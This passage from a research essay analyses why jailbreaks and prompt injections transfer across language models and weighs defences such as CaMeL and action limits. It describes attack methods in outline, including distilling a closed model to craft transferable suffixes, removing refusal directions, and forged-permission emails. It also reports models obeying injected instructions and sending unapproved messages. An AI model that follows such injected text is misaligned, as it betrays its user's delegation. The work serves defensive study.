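The ambiguity explanation also predicts that persona attacks will transfer better, since every model can read English, but it explains less well why they transferred so unevenly. AIM, a well-known persona jailbreak, worked extremely well on between three and six of the 20 models and poorly on most of the rest. This resembles the role-play jailbreak that often worked on GPT-4 but never on Claude. Differences in safety training explain both results more easily than differences in how the models read the prompts.

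### Training one model on another's answers

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by making pairs of models more alike through distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers. Zou and colleagues had proposed much the same test in 2023.

The teacher answered 52,000 harmless Alpaca instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned the student on those answers. They added 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests to the training data, because training on harmless answers alone would have destroyed its safety training. The student never saw how the teacher responded to a harmful request or a jailbreak.

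They did this with three pairs from different families. Training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on answers from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 produced the largest change, raising their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours per hundred to about 59. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the change happened early in training.

Transfer from student to teacher also rose in all three pairs. The researchers selected the attacks whose strength on the student exceeded a threshold and averaged their success on the teacher. This average rose at every threshold they tried, from 0.5 to 0.9.

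The teacher and the 10,329 prompts stayed the same, so no attack became any better at breaking the teacher. Transfer could rise only because different attacks were now strong on the student. For example, the AIM attack's average strength on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 started at almost 0.9 and fell sharply as the model trained on harmless answers from Llama 3.1, on which AIM was weak. Once AIM no longer counted as a strong attack on Qwen, up to 313 prompts that seldom worked on Llama dropped out of the transfer average.

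The student may have taken on the teacher's particular strengths and weaknesses, as the shared-representation explanation predicts. But anything that made the student generally more robust would also have raised transfer, because attacks that break robust models tend to work on other models. A useful control would be to train the same student on answers from a third model about as robust as the teacher. If transfer to the original teacher rose just as much, similarity to that teacher wouldn't be the reason. In the talk, Angell said there wasn't enough evidence to tell whether Qwen's new resistance to AIM came from Llama or was a side effect of fine-tuning.

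Distillation can also make a student model less safe, as the title of *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) states. But that couldn't easily explain the rise in transfer, because the additional attacks that succeed on a less safe student would be weak ones, and those would mostly fail on the teacher.

A second experiment gives better evidence because it used new attacks. The researchers searched for attack suffixes on each student before and after distillation. In all three pairs, the suffixes found after distillation worked better on the teacher than those found before. According to Angell, the gain was marginal for the smallest models but close to 50% or more for the larger ones. An attacker could therefore train a model on a closed model's harmless answers and use it to develop attacks that work better on the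 closed model.

Similar encodings may not fully explain even this result. The researchers removed the student's refusal direction to get a specific harmful answer from it, then searched for suffixes that would produce that answer. Distillation probably made the answer sound more like the teacher, so the suffixes may have worked better partly because they targeted wording the teacher readily produces. The experiment can't separate these possibilities with three pairs, one training setup and one kind of search.

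### Whether the flaw is deeper than safety training

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed because of "a deeper flaw in the representations computed by models", and not merely because safety training fails to generalise. Their evidence is consistent with this conclusion but doesn't establish it.

A listener at Angell's talk objected that Llama would encode harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell replied that similarity on harmless prompts is a weaker form of similarity, so finding any correlation with it is a stronger result. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but two models can still have similar encodings and very different vulnerabilities. Meade and colleagues had already found something close to this with Llama 2, whose chat version resisted suffixes that easily broke other models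 trained from the same base.

The explanations also conflict less than the paper implies. Safety training teaches a model to refuse when its activations resemble those for the harmful examples in its training. Suppose two models encode a harmful request disguised as fiction in much the same way, and far from how they encode plainly harmful requests. If their developers trained them to refuse only plain requests, both will probably answer the disguised one. The weakness is a gap in safety training, and it appears in both models because their representations are alike.

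An ambiguous email could work in the same way. If two models encode a stranger's order much as they would encode the user's, both may follow it. Shared representations would then explain why both models have the same weakness, but not whether it came from language or from training.

### Same data, separate training runs

Models with similar representations may also share training data or safety training, and either could be the real cause of transfer. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated some of these possibilities with 150 models of one billion parameters each. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order.

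For each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, they measured the share of a model's 20 answers that weren't refusals. They then correlated these shares between every pair of models. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate, which makes even identical models look different, so they corrected the raw correlation $r$ for how reliably each model's results could be reproduced:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_A \, \rho_B}}$$

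Here $\rho_A$ is the correlation between two halves of model A's answers, adjusted to the full 20, and $\rho_B$ is the same for model B.

| What the two models had in common | Corrected correlation | Prompts that reliably broke one model and also reliably broke the other |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run, data and safety training | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data and safety training | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Safety training | 0.779 | 58.7% |

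A prompt "reliably" broke a model if at least nine in ten of the answers weren't refusals.

Chang and colleagues emphasise the drop in the second row. Repeating pretraining on the same data produced a model with noticeably different weaknesses. The best of 91 jailbreak templates for one model was also the best for the other in only 27% of these pairs, compared with 67% when only the order of the safety training changed. They warn that a jailbreak found on one model is evidence about one training run.

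The last row shows that models with different pretraining data still broke on many of the same prompts, and that having the same data raised the correlation by only 0.032. Shared pretraining data therefore looks like a weak explanation for shared vulnerabilities, although some of the 25 datasets differed only in how their creators filtered them or removed duplicates. Data had more effect on how often a model broke, accounting for about half the variation.

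Some of the remaining agreement arises because every model tends to refuse the plainest requests and fail against the strongest templates. For 1,212 of the prompts, the researchers could subtract the average effect of each template and each request. The gap in correlation between copies from one pretraining run and models from separate runs on the same data then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Since a correlation can't be much above 1, the correlation between models from separate runs can have been no more than about 0.48 after the subtraction. Much of their agreement was therefore about which templates are strong and which requests are easy, as all the explanations predict.

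Safety training could account for much of the rest, since it was the same for all 150 models. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with different safety data and found almost the same gap between copies and separate runs, but the models within each comparison had still learned from the same safety data. Comparing models that share a pretraining run but learned safety from different data would be a better test of the safeguards explanation.

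The study also measured only whether models refused, not whether their answers were harmful and useful, and its automated judge missed many refusals. After a manual audit, the researchers lowered the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%. When they labelled 1,200 answers from four of the models by hand, copies from one run still agreed more than models from separate runs. Whether the same pattern holds for much larger models is unknown.

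Developers might also spread weaknesses by training models on one another's output. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) warns that a student model can inherit weakened safety from its teacher through training data that looks harmless, especially if the two share a base architecture. But models can develop similar representations without a common teacher. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tested whether distillation explains a pattern in how small models represent truth, and found the pattern was stronger in two models trained without a teacher, OLMo 2 and TinyLlama, than in two distilled Llama models. That result isn't about jailbreaks. The best jailbreak example is still Vicuna, which was trained to imitate ChatGPT, because suffixes developed on Vicuna also worked on GPT-3.5.

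### Attacks on text and attacks on activations

In 2024, Schaeffer et al. and Rando et al. separately tried to transfer image jailbreaks between models that accept images and text. These jailbreaks are images with small changes, tuned by computer to make a model comply with harmful requests. They almost never worked on a model they hadn't been tuned on, even when the researchers tuned one image on eight models at once.

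Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that whether an attack transfers depends on where it enters the model. They start with a simple case. Model A turns an input $x$ into activations $\phi(x)$ and computes its output as $\mathbf{w} \cdot \phi(x)$. Model B gives the same output for every input, but its activations are a rotated version of A's. Any change to the input changes both models' outputs in the same way, so attacks on inputs transfer perfectly.

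Now let an attacker add a vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ directly to the activations. If $Q$ is the rotation that relates the two models, the output changes by

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta} \;\text{ in model A} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbf{w} \cdot (Q\boldsymbol{\delta}) \;\text{ in model B}$$

The attacker chose $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to suit A, but the rotation points it in a different direction in B. For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the effect on B is typically about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the effect on A. With 4,096 dimensions, that is just over 1%, and the effect is as likely to help B as to harm it.

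Real models differ by more than a rotation, but the experiments mostly agree with the theory. Gupta and colleagues tuned 80 vectors and placed them before a harmful request, in positions normally filled by tokens from the user's text. These attacks often worked on the model they were tuned on but hardly ever on independently developed models. They did transfer among 13 versions of one small Llama model, which differed only in fine-tuning and had activations pointing in nearly the same directions. The attacks were inconsistent even on their source models, which makes the failures to transfer less informative.

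Image attacks behave more like attacks on activations than attacks on text, because each of these models has its own component for converting images into vectors for its language model. When the researchers bypassed that component and tuned the converted vectors directly, the attacks transferred. They also tuned text suffixes on pairs of image-and-text models. Success rates on other models ranged from 0% to 100% and were generally higher on those built on the same language model.

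A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, attributes the transfer of text attacks to a "shared, discrete tokenizer". But different companies usually use different tokenizers, so their models share the text of an attack rather than its tokens. Sharing the text isn't enough to make an attack transfer either, since many of the meaningless strings didn't transfer.

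These results are compatible with those of Angell and colleagues. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so two models whose activations differed only by a rotation would have the same nearest neighbours and a similarity of 1, even though an attack on one model's activations would fail on the other. Text attacks can transfer as long as the two models respond to text in similar ways, which could result from similar training as easily as from a deeper flaw.

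Chang and colleagues found direct evidence of this kind of hidden similarity in the refusal direction. Across 12 of their models, removing the model's own refusal direction raised the average share of plainly harmful requests it didn't refuse from 26% to 94%. Removing a direction taken from a different pretraining run on the same data had almost no effect. But when they first rotated that direction to match the target model, removing it had about 90% of the effect of removing the model's own. With a mismatched rotation, it had 4% of the effect.

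The models had apparently learned nearly the same refusal mechanism but stored it in different coordinates. The match may depend partly on the chat template, which is the fixed text and role tags around every message. About half of the data used to fit the rotation came from template tokens. Without those tokens, the directions no longer lined up well for one of the three pretraining runs. All 12 models had the same template and safety training, so the match could be weaker between models from different companies.

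## Judging instructions that are malicious only in context, and choosing a remedy

Most of the attacks in the earlier experiments use instructions that should never come from an email or web page. Other injections are ordinary requests that would be proper if someone else had sent them, or if the user had asked for something different. These injections best support the ambiguity explanation, because the text alone doesn't show whether a model should obey.

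### One email, three senders

Suppose an assistant reads an email that says only "Please mark this morning's message from the bank as read." It could come from Priya, who is the user's bookkeeper, from a stranger, or from an intruder who has broken into Priya's account. The right response also depends on what the user asked for:

| Sender | User asked for a summary of new email | User asked the assistant to do what Priya's emails request |
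|---|---|---|
| Priya | Mention the request, change nothing | Mark the message as read |
| A stranger | Change nothing | Change nothing |
| An intruder in Priya's account | Change nothing | Change nothing, although the email looks exactly like Priya's |

A model might follow an instruction to hide a bank's message from the user when the instruction came from someone with no authority to give it. This does no harm if the message is a newsletter, but if it is a fraud warning, the model has helped a thief hide it.

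*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* borrows five questions for such cases from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy. The questions are who sent the request, who receives the result, whose interests are at stake, what the action is, and on whose authority the assistant would act. Most of the cases here depend on the sender and the authority, and the assistant can't verify either from the email.

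Fixed rules handle this badly. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor for prompt injections, is instructed that if the user's task is to read an email from Alice, instructions in Alice's email don't count as an injection. Under that rule, the monitor would let through a request from Priya even when the user wanted only to read her email, and probably the intruder's request too. A rule against all instructions in emails would stop the assistant from acting in the one case where the user wanted it to.

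No policy can get both of the emails from Priya's account right when the user has told the assistant to do what Priya asks. Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant acts on the email. The two emails look the same, so $p$ is the same for both, and

$$P(\text{obeys the intruder}) + P(\text{ignores Priya}) = p + (1 - p) = 1$$

An assistant that acts on 90% of such emails obeys the intruder 90% of the time and ignores Priya 10% of the time. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* proves that this tradeoff exists for any two situations that look identical to the assistant but call for different actions. The proof doesn't show that every deployment contains such a pair, and an extra check, such as asking the user, can remove one. It also doesn't show how much harm the errors cause, which depends on how common intruders are and what the action can do.

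### How well models use the facts they have

The same paper tested whether models take account of what the user delegated. The test used the paper's paired business emails, where one email in each pair claims that the assistant already has permission to reply. The user asked for either a summary alone or both a summary and replies.

| Share of emails the assistant answered | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, email claims permission | Replies requested |
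|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97–98% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | nearly 100% |

The assistants should have answered 0% of the emails when asked for a summary and about 100% when asked for replies. The claim of permission made little difference, since they answered about as many neutral emails. They had enough information to decide correctly, because the user wanted only a summary, but they often didn't use it. That looks more like a gap in training than a problem with language, although the system prompt was somewhat ambiguous because it also allowed actions that fit verifiable company policy. Meta-SecAlign did worse than the model it started from, so training against injected commands evidently doesn't teach a model what its user has delegated.

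Newer models were better at judging such instructions, but unevenly. In one test, a colleague's email combined a task the user had approved with a request to message an outsider, which she had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that external messages needed her approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Some of the ambiguity therefore came from the user not stating this rule, and the models differed greatly in how they acted without it.

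The best evidence that ambiguity helps attacks carry over between models comes from emails containing forged evidence of the user's permission. With up to 45 tries per scenario, an automated attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for the unrefined emails. The best emails then worked, unchanged, 92.6% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4. The ambiguity explanation predicts this very high transfer between companies, because any model that acts on real permission is exposed if forged permission looks the same.

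Two details weaken that conclusion. The system prompt told the assistant not to ask the user before sending, which ruled out the obvious way to settle a doubt. In its reasoning, Claude also treated the forged permission as something the user had said, though it came from someone else's email. Some of the attack's success probably came from this role confusion, which better training or clearer marking of where text comes from could reduce.

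### Injections that fit the user's task

If models judge an instruction partly by whether it belongs to the task, injections that fit the task should succeed more often than injections that replace it. In August 2026, Dave Fisher, who runs a one-person alignment company, reported such a difference on the forum LessWrong. Models answered a question about the weather using a tool whose output contained an injected instruction. Instructions to include a nonsense string in the answer succeeded in 88.5% of attempts, compared with 34.4% for instructions to reply with only the string.

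Fisher tested 42 models, but these figures come from 96 attempts per condition, six on each of 16 models. His first comparison changed both the demand and the tone, so he added a condition that kept the calm tone and changed only the demand. Tone made little difference, since an aggressive demand for the string alone succeeded 38.5% of the time.

However, the 88.5% figure is a poor guide to real attacks. The test used one question and one string, and adding a nonsense string to a correct forecast hardly hurts anyone. The string also looked like part of a test. Qwen 3.5 recognised the injection in 62 of 86 trials but often complied anyway, reasoning about what the grader wanted. Fisher also found four scoring and design errors of his own and fixed them by rescoring saved answers. The gap of 54 percentage points is more believable, because the same models faced both demands.

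Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, ran a much larger comparison of seven models on 1,399 language tasks. Some injections had goals unrelated to the task, such as advertising a product. Others asked for a wrong or harmful answer that looked like a response to the task, such as a workshop announcement with the wrong starting time. All the models received the same injections. An attack on a task counted as a success if at least one of three injections worked and the model didn't make the same error without the injection. A language model judged the answers and agreed with human experts 91% to 93% of the time.

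| Share of tasks where an injection succeeded | Unrelated goal | Wrong answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

The other two models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, followed the same pattern. For every model, one attempt at a wrong answer succeeded more often than three attempts at an unrelated goal. The pattern also held for agents with tools, but that comparison is less fair because an injection that fitted the task only had to trigger a particular tool call, while one with an unrelated goal usually had to change the agent's environment.

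The goals differ in each column, so the table doesn't show that an attacker with one fixed goal would gain by making it fit the task. A wrong starting time may be easier to get from a model than an advertisement. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question open. Korgul and colleagues adapted the wording of injections to the user's task and saw success rates shift, but their edits were light and their sample was small.

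Both explanations have some support here. A document is supposed to determine the answer, so text about what the answer should be resembles ordinary information, and a model can't reject it as off topic. But identical injections produced wrong answers five times as often on DeepSeek's model as on Gemini. The models' different reasoning settings may explain part of that gap, but training probably explains much of it.

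How much the user's request leaves open also matters. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted tasks into three groups: those where the user specified everything, those where the user left details to a document ("pay this bill"), and those where the user left the action itself open ("do the tasks on my to-do list"). On an undefended GPT-4o mini, a standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the action was open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern. The open-action group is small, though. Its reported percentages are all consistent with a total of only 24 cases.

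### What the impossibility proofs establish

Two theoretical papers prove limits on safety training against jailbreaks, and neither proof relies on ambiguous language. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part $P_-$ and a well-behaved part $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1 - \alpha) P_+$$

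Safety training makes $\alpha$ small. But each sentence of a prompt that sounds like $P_-$ is evidence that the rest of the text will too, so the model shifts weight towards $P_-$. If $\beta$ measures how strongly an average sentence from $P_-$ favours it over $P_+$, there is a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences that brings the model's average behaviour to within $\epsilon$ of the bad part's level. With $\alpha$ at one in 66 million, $\beta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about 4.3 sentences. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer would add only 1.4 sentences.

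The proof assumes that training leaves some of the bad part in place, that this part behaves badly after any prompt, and that its sentences stay distinguishable from the good part's. Nobody knows how to extract such a part from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to stand in for it. Prompting the ordinary chat version with a few sentences of the copy's text was enough to make it behave badly too. The tests covered behaviours such as disagreeableness but not dangerous instructions.

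If the assumptions hold, training that makes a behaviour rare without eliminating it leaves a prompt that brings it back. The theorem doesn't give the share of attackers' attempts that will succeed, because attackers don't have the bad part to copy from. It applies equally to two models whose measured attack success rates differ seventeenfold. It also doesn't imply transfer, since

$$\text{for every model, some prompt works} \;\not\Rightarrow\; \text{some prompt works on every model}$$

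Inferring the right side from the left would require another assumption, such as that different companies' models contain similar bad parts. Overlapping pretraining data might make that roughly true, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, divide a prompt into a concept, which is what the user wants to know, and a query, which is the wording around it. They assume that the concept determines which answers are possible, that harmful answers remain possible after safety training, and that an attacker who changes the query can move the model's probabilities a distance $\epsilon$ towards those answers. The probability that a jailbreak exists is then at least

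$$1 - \gamma_s\,\bigl(1 - \Phi(a_\epsilon)\bigr)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $a_\epsilon$ grows with the attacker's power and the proportion of possible answers that are harmful. The factor $\gamma_s$ measures how heavily training concentrates models in the safest region, compared with spreading them evenly.

When harmful answers greatly outnumber safe ones, $\Phi(a_\epsilon)$ approaches 1 and so does the bound. But if training is good enough to make $\gamma_s$ very large, the bound can fall below zero, where it rules out nothing. The probability is taken over the models that training might produce, not over an attacker's attempts, so it can't be read as an attack success rate.

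Su and colleagues also showed that better training still helps. They changed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which Wei and colleagues had also blamed for jailbreaks. For harmful requests, the new penalty measures drift from the starting model's answers to a version of the request that asks for an ethical response. The average attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another, with a slight loss of helpfulness.

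### Limiting what the system may do

When the text can't settle whether to obey, developers can limit what any text can make the system do. This is also the NCSC's advice. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, puts it into practice by splitting the work, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
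3. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages and extracts values from them, such as a date or an amount. It can't send instructions to the planning model.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to those values and uses them to restrict where the data can go.

An injection can change a value but can't add a step, and the tags limit the harm that a false value can do.

If the user asks for a summary, the program contains no step that marks messages as read, so no email can cause the assistant to mark them. If she asks the assistant to do what Priya's emails request, the planning model would have to write the program before anything has read those emails. CaMeL therefore blocks Priya's requests along with the intruder's, even though the user wants Priya's carried out.

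*ARGUS* (2026) calls a task context-dependent if the correct next action depends on what the agent reads along the way. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built 60 such tasks for *AgentDyn*. In each one, the agent needs to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. They point out that the same instruction can be trustworthy in a website's own interface but suspicious in a customer review.

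| Defence on AgentDyn | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, GPT-4o | 53% | 38% |
| ProtectAI (a filter), GPT-4o | 0% | 1% |
| DRIFT (a plan that can change during the task), GPT-4o | 30% | 1% |
| CaMeL, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| None, Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 12% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 55% | 9% |

CaMeL's score of zero for completed tasks fairly reflects how it performs on this kind of work, but not on agent tasks in general. By Li and colleagues' count, only 6 of the 97 tasks in the older AgentDojo benchmark require the agent to change its plan. Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL on that benchmark and found it the most effective defence overall, though it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models. Progent, which restricts the agent's tools and updates the restrictions during the task, reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points.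 Meta-SecAlign has the best balance in the table, but its 9% figure was measured with one well-known attack template, not with attackers who adapt.

CaMeL has other drawbacks. Developers have to document the format of every tool's output in advance, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes as a modest, one-time job. The extra model calls make it much slower than simple filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026). Agents that operate a computer through its screen need far more complicated plans, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that larger commercial models kept at most 57% of their performance. An attacker might also steer such an agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. CaMeL also depends on someone writing the right policies, and *SoK* (2026) warns that several permitted flows of data can still combine into a harmful one.

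### From symptom to remedy

The remedy depends on why the model obeyed:

| What testers see | Likely cause | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model obeys plainly malicious text in any style, while other models ignore it | A gap in safety training | Training on such attacks | Needless refusals and ignored instructions, unless the training data includes legitimate ones |
| Success falls sharply when the same command stops sounding like the user | Misread roles | Stronger marking of where text comes from | Retraining, and changes that only the model's developer can make |
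| Careful people with the same information can't tell either | The text doesn't settle the question | Limits on actions, or a check outside the text | Lost tasks and delays |

People are an imperfect standard for the last test. In their essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan recall a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search employees. But if well-informed people can't tell a genuine request from a forged one, training a model on more examples of the same text is unlikely to help.

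Suppose a coding assistant uploads a file of passwords in 30 of 100 attempts after reading a command to do so on a web page, while another company's model does so once. The testers rewrite the command so that it no longer resembles a user's message, and the first assistant still uploads the file 28 times. Mistaking the command for the user's can't explain much of that, so the developer should train the model against such commands and check that it still follows installation instructions when the user asks it to. If the rewrite had cut the number to 3, stronger marking of where text comes from would have been the better choice. In either case, a rule that blocks uploads of password files would have almost no downside in the meantime.

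Suppose an accounts assistant receives an email from a supplier's real address with new bank details. Assistants from three companies all pay the new account, whether the change is genuine or a thief has taken over the address. An accountant who sees only the email can't tell the difference. Training the assistants to reject such emails would make them reject genuine changes too. A better remedy is to let the assistant pay only accounts on an approved list, and to have a person phone the supplier on a known number before adding one. For twenty changes a year, twenty phone calls are a small burden compared with the loss from one misdirected payment. An assistant that handles hundreds of such decisions a day can't wait for a phone call each time, so its owner would have to give up some of the tasks or accept some of the risk.
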